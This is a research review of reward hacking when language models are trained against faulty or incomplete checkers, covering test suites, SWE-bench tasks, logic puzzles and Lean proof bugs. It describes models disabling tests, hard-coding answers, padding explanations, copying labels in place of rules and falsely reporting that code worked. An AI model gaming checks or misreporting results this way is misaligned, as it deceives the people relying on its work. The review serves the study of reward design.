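Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly on the proxy reward, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they had kept solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to cheat.

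After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rate rose to 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This is good evidence that the few bad examples caused the later hacking, at least in that model.

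The mechanism is consistent with how GRPO works. Reinforcement learning can reward a hack only if the model produces it, and a few examples can be enough to make the model do so occasionally. If one output in a group uses the hack and passes while the honest attempts fail, it gets a very large advantage, as in the earlier example where one output in eight passed.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three smaller models with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks in a fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 examples. The models started hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. With 5%, one Qwen model's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%, compared with roughly 50% for the larger shares, but a Llama model reached about 80% in all three cases.

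The examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, changed the target to a number it could reach. Under the repair test, both models exploited an unsound checker, because the task's own test would have rejected their answers if run in a clean copy with the original numbers.

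Some of this behaviour carried over to ordinary programming exercises. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after. Most of these hacks hard-coded the test answers rather than disabling the test. The percentages are approximate because a language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

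### Predicting the damage from the checker alone

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested whether a measurement other than the initial error rate can predict what training will do, using a task in which the model explains access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A program tries all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision.

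The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation includes. For example, one explanation cited eight features, including all three that mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its score was about 0.55.

The researchers audited the seven faulty checkers by giving them pairs of explanations with different true scores. A checker's selection error is how often it preferred the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. They also measured the average gap between the checker's score and the true score, which is positive if the checker scores too high on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker. The model's true reward started at 0.731 and reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact checker. Such an audit can be done before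 training, but the researchers ran the one in the table after these runs, so they could use it only to explain the results in hindsight.

| What the faulty checker does | Failure by the repair test | Selection error | Average gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only the decision | Insufficient checks | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Tests whether the cited features settle the decision, but ignores extra ones | Insufficient checks | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
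| Scores recall but not precision | Insufficient checks | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature's citation status 15% of the time | Unsound checker | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | Unsound checker | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Uses rules with one missing | Unsound checker | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats similar features as the same | Unsound checker, arguably | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

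The missing rule makes the checker unsound in the same way a wrong answer key would. The last row is arguable because somebody might have chosen broad categories on purpose, and then finer ones would be an added check.

Selection error separated harmful checkers from nearly harmless ones. Every checker with a selection error of 0.09 or less left the model above 0.80, and every checker at 0.19 or more left it below its starting point. The same was true at two other misreading rates, 5% and 30%. The language-model judge shows why ranking matters. The audit found that it rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one, although the researchers had informally expected hacking because it overrated the model's first explanations.

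The average gap helped distinguish the types of failure. Two of the generous checkers, the one that ignored extra features and the one that scored only recall, led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Random misreading lowered the quality of explanations without causing padding. The checker that scored only the decision was also generous, but nearly every output had the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal and 137 of 150 training steps produced no update. Predicting this failure would take a short pilot run as well as an audit.

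The researchers then repeated the training in a second implementation, this time running the audit first. The same two checkers led to padding again, but the audit could not predict the amount of damage. A formula the researchers had fitted to the first set of runs predicted losses, relative to exact training, of 0.31 for the checker that ignored extra features and 0.39 for the checker that scored only the decision. The actual losses were 0.08 and 0.03, respectively. The researchers also tried 14 real access policies. The audit gave similar results, but the task was so easy that training had little effect and any damage was indistinguishable from zero.

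All three checkers with insufficient checks did harm, compared with only one of the four unsound checkers. Insufficient checks are not necessarily worse in general, since the unsound checker that rewarded "python" destroyed almost all of a model's accuracy. In both experiments, harm depended on whether the checker ranked bad outputs at least as high as good ones and whether the model could easily produce the bad ones.

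### Errors that nobody planted

Planting an error lets researchers see what it causes, but not how common it is in real checkers. Egashira and colleagues chose the word "python" themselves and tested only phrases that the model already used fairly often. They note that a real checker may have several faults that interact. The hacks in o4-mini's solutions arose naturally, but the 1.2% rate comes from one model on one task where editing the test was easy. Researchers have to train against existing tests to study the errors that "ship with a deployed suite" (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026).

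The design also excludes goals that a program can't check, because the experimenter needs a program to compute the true reward. In the arithmetic task, for instance, the true reward depends only on whether the sum is correct, so the experiment can't cover a user who also wants an explanation that a child could follow.

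## Training experiments with tests that cover too little

Real test suites often run as intended but leave some cases untested. To measure how these gaps affect training, researchers train the same model on the same tasks twice, once with a thin suite and once with a fuller one. The results conflict. Thin suites did no measurable harm on short Python exercises and had mixed effects on larger software tasks, but on logic puzzles, a checker that tested too little led a model to stop solving the problem altogether.

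### Three tests or a hundred

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two test suites for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original suite has about 3 tests per exercise, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. Half the runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other half for passing the generated ones. The two halves were otherwise the same, each using 250 exercises, GRPO with eight samples per exercise, 400 steps and five random seeds. The main model was a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two other models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta, had 1 to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained the same way.

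The author preregistered the study, writing down the main questions and the thresholds for answering them before the data existed. The author labels everything else exploratory, because someone who searches finished data can nearly always find a pattern. In the table, a mismatch is a program that passes the original tests but fails the generated ones.

| Finding for the Qwen model | Result | Status |
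|---|---|---|
| Lead of the fuller tests on exercises outside the training set | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 | Preregistered |
| Rank correlation between a forecast made before training and mismatches during training | 0.80 | Preregistered |
| Mismatches among rewarded programs, first and last quarter of training | 14.5% and 15.2% | Preregistered |
| Real bugs among the mismatches | 48% | Exploratory |
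| Lead of the fuller tests on outside exercises with thin suites | 1.60 points | Exploratory |

Both sets of models improved on the outside exercises, as scored by the generated tests, and they finished almost level. Before the runs, the author had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would still count as harmless, and the upper bound on the gap was half of that. Five seeds were too few to reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so a small loss remains possible. Training reward, however, was 8.37 points higher with the thin suite than with the fuller one, so anyone who judged the runs by reward would have preferred the models trained with the thin tests.

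The forecast came from a small audit before training, in which the author sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both test suites on them. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the generated ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the generated ones, the leakiness is 0.4. Exercises with high leakiness were nearly always the ones that later produced many mismatches, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 in the other two models. Because 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the mismatches, someone with limited time could use the audit to choose which exercises to write more tests for first.

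Mismatches sometimes occur because the generated tests reject correct code, use inputs that the exercise rules out, or assume a different convention. In the exploratory part of the study, the author classified all 2,821 mismatches from the Qwen runs and confirmed real bugs in 48%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 60%. This means that roughly 7% of all rewarded programs from the Qwen model contained a real bug. The first version of the classification rules had put the share of mismatches with real bugs at 69%, and this figure fell as the author found more faults in the generated tests. The shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%.

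Training could have reinforced these bugs, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were mismatches and received all the positive advantage. Yet the mismatches' share of rewarded programs didn't grow. The author then preregistered a longer test, with 800 steps and three seeds for each of the two smaller models, and again found no growth. This result is reliable for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more than half the time.

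The author tentatively suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach new ones. On 9 of 11 exercises that kept producing mismatches, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the accepted errors of untrained models as after training. On the exercise that was the largest lasting source of mismatches, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. A ceiling effect may also explain part of the flatness. On exercises where every passing sample in the initial audit was a mismatch, about 95% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed results were also mismatches, which left little room for an increase.

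The last row of the table shows the weakest finding. Qwen models trained on fuller tests scored higher on outside exercises with thin test suites, but DeepSeek models trained the same way scored 1.39 points lower. Five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference for Qwen.

### What a bug report leaves unsaid

Audits of SWE-bench found that tests for larger software tasks also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a training set built from issues in open-source projects. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each condition that the tests required a fix to satisfy and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. For every flagged condition, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The condition counted as an error only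 if the tests rejected the alternative fix and the agent's model considered that fix a reasonable reading of the issue.

By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%) reject a reasonable fix. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of 45 flagged conditions. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

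As in SWE-bench, the tests come from the code change that solved the issue. Whoever wrote the tests knew the names of the new functions, the wording of the error messages and what else the change would include, but whoever wrote the issue did not. About half of the errors involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Interfaces that the issue doesn't name, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. Such tests can be useful to the project because they protect the code that its developers chose, but they are unfair as a reward because the model sees only the issue. Competitive programming mostly avoids this problem by stating exactly which outputs are correct.

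Zhang and colleagues therefore usually repaired the issue and left the tests alone. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the untrained model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Repaired tasks gained an average of 2.1 passes in eight, while unchanged tasks that they measured again showed no average gain. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed both a check for leaked solutions and a second audit.

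A test already checked every one of these unstated wishes, so they are not examples of intent that can't be checked. The fault was in the written task, which left out requirements that the checker enforced.

### Training on audited tasks

To find out whether these errors matter, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on several sets of 512 tasks. One set contained original SWE-Gym tasks. Another contained only tasks that had passed the audit, with the same mix of difficulty. The table gives the average share of tasks solved over three seeds on 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on SWE-bench Pro V2:

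| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The two groups' scores overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks scored higher than every run on original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the gain came mostly from replacing bad tasks with good ones.

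The third row tests the common practice of dropping tasks that a model never solves, on the grounds that they teach it nothing. In *Kimi-Dev*, for example, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) initially discarded every task on which all 16 attempts failed, and brought tasks back once the model could solve them. Never-solved tasks do tend to be bad ones. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding models, found more low-quality tasks among them. In the original set of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that were sometimes solved.

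Dropping tasks that the model never solves barely changes what it learns, because a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. Never-solved tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that produced an update. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved produced 19.5% of the updates, and a filter based on pass rates keeps these tasks.

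One such task asked for a warning about an outdated way of passing data to the pandas library. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the real fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed used that sentence, and four others failed only because they worded the warning differently, so GRPO rewarded the wording rather than the fix.

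### Adding tests against wrong patches

The last row of the table shows a test of the opposite repair, rejecting more wrong work. Zhang and colleagues counted 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks as wrong. They counted a patch only if both models judged it incorrect and a short script showed that it broke something the original code did correctly. One pandas patch passed every test but ignored the `into` option. The rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete, so it could undercount wrong patches. It could also overcount them, because when two researchers checked 15 of the patches marked wrong, one agreed with the label on only 10 and the other on only 12.

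They turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks and trained again. The reward on those tasks was about 13 points lower than before because the new tests rejected more patches. When they ran these tests on patches from the earlier runs, the reward fell by about as much. In the two seeds they could compare, training with the new tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. Benchmark scores didn't change detectably.

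This null result has two limits. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, so most wrong patches still earned full reward. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, as the attacks on SWE-bench showed, so a model could have started writing fewer wrong patches without its score changing. The share of passing patches that would have failed the new tests is more informative. It stayed at about 19% on the 143 tasks throughout the runs without those tests, so the incomplete tests accepted wrong work at a steady rate, as with MBPP.

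In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training benefited from better tests. They started with 17,861 software tasks that had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. An auditing model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and at least one earned full reward on 5,351 of the tasks (30%). The researchers strengthened the tests for most of those tasks, allowing only checks that followed from the issue or from established public behaviour. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks with either the old tests or the new ones.

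The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the old tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The model trained with the new tests looked worse during training, however, because after 250 steps it had passed all eight attempts on only 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other model.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests known to be too weak, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 28% of theirs. Liu and colleagues also trained for longer, and they permanently removed each task once the model passed it on all eight attempts. If all eight solutions were wrong, the model lost a task it hadn't learned, which could have made weak tests more harmful. This is conjecture, since nobody repeated the comparison without removing tasks.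 Liu and colleagues' result also comes from single runs, while differences between seeds in Zhang and colleagues' study were often two points or more.

### A shortcut that works on every puzzle

In all of these experiments, a wrong program usually resembled an honest attempt. On the train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, by contrast, some models stopped attempting the task and listed labels instead of stating a rule. In the simplest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good answer, written in a logic programming language, is

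`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

A model can answer with the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. It can also answer `eastbound(train0).`, which just repeats the label. A checker that tests only the labels accepts both.

Helff and colleagues distinguish general rules from copied labels by renaming the objects. They change `train0` to `t1`, `car0` to `c1` and so on, keep the colours and all other properties, and test the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works because it doesn't depend on names, while the copied label fails because there is no longer a train called `train0`. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on closed models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches lists disguised as general rules, such as one GPT-5 once wrote whose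 conditions were just the names of particular cars joined by "or".

They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, 250 in each. These are the models that used any shortcuts:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
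| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles. GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Longer reasoning also helped it find real rules, and its accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

The paper's summary attributes shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards in general, a stronger claim than these counts support. Nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano. Two OLMo-3 models, which are publicly known to have been trained with verifiable rewards, used none. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. No model without such training used a shortcut, but those models also differ from the others in many other respects.

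A training experiment by Helff and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that a checker with no fault in its code can cause reward hacking by testing too little. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the checker that tests labels and the other with the checker that renames objects first. For the first copy, the scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the score for matching labels kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by the end. The second copy showed almost no gap at any point. There was only one run of each kind, so the timing might vary between seeds, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

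### Hidden tests and self-testing

Good tests may also change how a model checks its own work. The evidence comes from two reports by Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks for language models. In both, the company trained models on its own tasks, for which experts had written detailed requirements and tests that the models couldn't see.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that a solution passed, or zero if the solution broke any test of existing behaviour. For example, a solution that passed 3 of 12 requested checks and broke no existing tests received 0.25. The model's scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, with its DeepSWE score rising from 31.0% to 43.4%.

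They then compared attempts by the original and trained models on tasks that only the trained model had solved. One task required default parameter values for both named and unnamed functions. The original model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions, and its tests passed because they didn't include any named ones. The trained model started from the named example in the instructions and then tried several other forms, looking for cases its code might not handle.

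These examples come only from the trained model's successes, which favours it, so they can't show how often its habits changed. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, measured related habits over all attempts by a model from NVIDIA. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the share of attempts in which the model wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6% after training. The share in which it ran tests after its last code change rose from 83.9% to 91.9%. On DeepSWE, where the model already wrote such files in 82.6% of attempts, the share rose only to 85.9%.

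In one example, the task was to make a project read a new settings entry. The original model wrote code with a mistake in it, ran the existing tests, and reported that everything worked, although none of those tests covered the new entry. The trained model made the same mistake but wrote a temporary test for the entry, which failed, and then fixed the code.

One would expect this if hidden tests covered the whole request, because a model that finds its own errors earns more reward. But neither study trained a second model on the same tasks with weaker tests, so the change might have come from any training on software tasks, or from the detailed instructions. Mehta and Chen also found no gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the score went from 73.3% to 72.8%. The company built the tasks, ran the training and chose which attempts to describe, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat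 the experiment with a weaker set of tests.

Training a model to write tests can also reward tests that cover too little. In *Kimi-Dev*, a test earned reward if it failed on the broken code and passed after the reference fix was applied. A test can meet both conditions and still miss most of what the issue describes. Yang and colleagues found that bad tests were occasionally rewarded, which they attributed to tests that didn't fully reproduce the reported bug.

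### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared thin and fuller checkers used different models, tasks and lengths of training:

| Study | Parameters | Steps | Wrong work that the thin checker accepted | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | 1 to 1.5 billion | 400 or 800 | Bugs specific to an exercise | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 billion | 80 | Patches that break nearby code | No |
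| Liu and colleagues | 4 billion | 350 | Plausible but incomplete or wrong patches | Not measured directly |
| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | About 500 | A list of labels, on any puzzle | Yes, after step 250 |

The most plausible explanation is that the studies differ in whether one shortcut works across tasks. Listing labels works on every train puzzle, so when it earns a reward on one, the update makes it more likely on the others. A bug in a median function earns nothing on an exercise about dates. Earlier experiments support this explanation. Planted errors that followed one pattern could make accuracy collapse, while wrong answer keys that differed from question to question usually did less damage. But this is an inference from comparing separate studies, because nobody has taken one set of tasks and varied only how widely a shortcut applies.

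A shortcut also has to be easier to find than the honest solution. GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of the hard puzzles but listed labels on 74% of them. On such puzzles a shortcut can be the only output in its group that earns a reward, which is when GRPO reinforces it most. Shortcuts and honest solutions are less distinct in programming exercises, because a subtly wrong program is usually a failed attempt at a correct one.

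*The Verification Horizon* gives some evidence on which tricks help a model pass tests, based on a review of software tasks attempted by one of the researchers' own models. The model fitted its code too closely to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and those attempts passed 8.4 percentage points less often than average. It retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those passed 12.3 points more often than average. Such tricks may be more common on hard tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each trick. But they fit the idea that code written to pass particular tests often fails others, while copying a solution works wherever one exists.

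Longer training gives a model more chances to find a shortcut. In the puzzle experiment, the problem was not yet visible at step 200. OLMo-3 32B used no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, used 13. This difference suggests that training length matters, but 13 is a small number, and shortcut use did not grow over 800 steps on MBPP. If length matters, it probably matters only where a general shortcut exists.

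Claims about the effect of model size are the most speculative. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, because a stronger model will find gaps that a weaker one missed. Its experiments show better results after filtering tasks and monitoring behaviour, but they don't compare models of different sizes on the same fixed tests. The puzzle counts are partial evidence against this argument, since GPT-5 used only 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used 368. A more capable model may find more shortcuts but need them less.

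Larger models might make errors that are harder to notice, even if training doesn't make errors more common. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs that had passed MBPP's tests and judged which were correct. For programs by a small model, they ranked a correct program above a wrong one 89% and 79% of the time. For programs they had written themselves, the rates fell to 62% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The two sets of programs differed, so harder exercises may explain part of the drop. Each model did about as badly when judging the other's programs, which suggests the difficulty came from the programs rather than from a model judging its own work.

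## What machine-checked proofs settle and what they leave open

Every test suite in these experiments, thin or full, ran programs on a finite list of inputs. A proof checker accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every permitted input. The check is automatic, so its result can also serve as a reward. Proof checking comes closer than any other method to ruling out unsound checkers, so when it accepts an incorrect program, the specification is usually at fault.

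### What a proof checker certifies

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification consists of preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. The verifier translates the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that no permitted input leads to an output that violates the postconditions. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs, a person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

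To verify a median function, someone has to define the median formally. A common textbook definition is that at least half of the numbers are no larger than the median and at least half are no smaller. For a list $x$ of length $n$ and a result $m$, the postcondition is

$$\#\{i : x_i \le m\} \ge \frac{n}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \#\{i : x_i \ge m\} \ge \frac{n}{2}.$$

The middle-element program from earlier meets this condition for every list. For [1, 3, 5, 9] it returns 5, and three entries are no larger than 5 while two are no smaller. A proof checker would be right to accept the program, although the intended answer was 4. The proof covers all inputs, but the postcondition allows any number from 3 to 5 here. By the repair test, this is a case of insufficient checks, because the program would fail a postcondition that required the average of the two middle entries.

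### What must still be trusted

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, explains that trust in a Lean proof depends on the kernel's code. A bug that lets the kernel accept a false statement is called a soundness bug. Even one is serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they pushed a fix an hour after someone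 reported a minimal version of the exploit.

AI systems helped find other bugs that summer. An earlier release note from Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one in the kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later version fixed three more that AI testing had found and OpenAI had reported. A second kernel is some protection, but according to Lean, one false proof also passed nanoda, an independent implementation. Flaws outside the kernel can also let bad proofs through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in a string function.

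*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that relying on one small kernel creates a single point of failure. The bugs support that criticism, but they are clear cases of an unsound checker. The developers could fix them without changing any theorem, and rechecking an old proof with the repaired kernel shows whether it relied on a bug.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, depended on a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug let a proof-search command called `apply?` report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a warning that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises reward. The three proofs show that the model used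 the loophole, but not that training made it do so more often. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager on whether such models will exploit Lean's soundness bugs. One of the bettors notes that it is unclear whether all the bugs OpenAI reported came from a deliberate search.

A writer can cheat in Lean without exploiting a bug. Lean lets writers mark an unfinished proof with the placeholder `sorry` and declare axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A writer who declares the theorem itself as an axiom can complete the proof by citing it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems stated in Lean, therefore accepts only Lean's three standard axioms. It also forbids `native_decide`, a command that requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

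Software adds another gap, between the proof and the running program. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a safety proof describes a mathematical model of execution, which the real machine may not match. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that running a verified version of the compression library zlib on generated inputs revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use.

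*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested what proof checking can catch by planting errors in proofs about simple games. Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs. A separate audit of the theorem statements flagged all six theorems that were true only because nothing could satisfy their premises. Lean's kernel may accept such theorems. Neither step caught theorems about the wrong goal or errors planted in the rules of the modelled games, because those proofs were valid but concerned a different game or goal from the intended one.

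### Formal specifications for real bug fixes

Bug reports don't come with formal specifications, so *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides them for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it computed the wrong bounds. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and to have at least one point on each of its edges. Without the second condition, a function that always returned an enormous box would pass verification.

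A language model drafted each specification after seeing the issue, the old code, the gold patch and the tests. Verifying every function that a fix calls would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues replaced the unchanged functions with axioms about their behaviour, and ran the real functions on many inputs to look for violations. To test the specification, they required that the gold patch, translated into the verifier's language, pass verification and that the old buggy code fail. Most mutants, which are copies of the fix with one small alteration, also had to fail. Finally, language models searched for correct code that the specification rejected and wrong code that it accepted.

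Ma and colleagues gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. Where the model had a verifier, the figures are averages over three verifiers:

| Help given besides the issue | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

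Providing a correct specification raised the pass rate by 10.1 points. A specification also shows which functions need work, but providing the location alone raised the rate by only 3.2 points. Some of the remaining 6.9 points may come from requirements that the issue left out. The model that drafted the specifications had access to the hidden tests and made the specifications strict enough that any code meeting them would pass those tests. Audits have found that such tests often require more than the issue states.

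Ma and colleagues also checked the patches that the model had written without help. Another model wrote new tests, and a patch was refuted if it failed a test that the gold patch passed. The share of tasks solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. This drop of 26.8 percentage points is a share of all 500 tasks and amounts to 31.5% of the patches that had passed, though the paper describes it as about a quarter of them. Because the refutations came from tests, not proofs, some of the refuted patches may be correct despite differing from the gold patch.

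The paper's claim that only a formal specification closes this gap is less secure, because the stricter scoring was different for formal and English specifications. With a specification in structured English, the model's code passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of tasks, but it survived a search for differences from the gold patch on only 80.0%. With formal specifications, the rate fell by only 0.9 points under the stricter scoring, but that scoring checked whether the code verified against the specification and did not include the search. If the specification left something out, the verifier would miss errors that the search might catch.

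### The boundary between intent and specification

When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too few of the functions that had to change to resolve the issue. The rest of the code could do anything and still pass verification. By the repair test, these are insufficient checks, because someone could fix them by specifying the missing functions.

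In their audit, Ma and colleagues call a specification "sound" if the intended behaviour satisfies it, so that correct code can pass verification, and "complete" if no buggy code can pass. An unsound specification in this sense rejects correct work, unlike an unsound checker, which accepts wrong work.

The specifications that the model wrote failed the audit 92% of the time for tasks it failed to solve, compared with 51% for tasks it solved. A faulty specification may lead to a faulty patch, but a hard task could also cause both. The 51% rate means that the model often fixed the bug while misdescribing what a fix required.

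Ma and colleagues state that no guarantee can connect a formal specification to an intent expressed in ordinary language. They infer the intent from the issue, the human-written tests and the gold patch. If none of these mentions something a person wants, such as the warning about missing sensor readings, the specification omits it and the proof still succeeds. They also couldn't prove that the axioms matched the real functions, or that the verified fix matched the Python patch, but they could look for mismatches by running the code. They had no comparable way to test the specification against what a person wants.

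When Ma and colleagues extended the method to 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed with every verifier. Most of these failed because the patch only renamed or moved code, which preconditions and postconditions can't express.

### Verified programs that failed

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 of the logical conditions it had generated from the code and its specifications, but what those conditions covered varied by component:

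| Component | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | The code computes the function that a mathematical model defines |
| Hash map (a person wrote the code and specification) | The code behaves like an abstract table of keys and values |
| Post-quantum encryption, and the SSH prototype for secure remote login | No overflows, out-of-bounds accesses or reads of uninitialized data |

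The defects Philipp describes were in components of the last kind. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, packs a message into a grid of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof succeeded, and the code passed the standard test vectors for that version. The test vectors for larger versions exposed the error.

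In the SSH prototype, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. Again every proof succeeded, and the opening exchange with another machine appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation.

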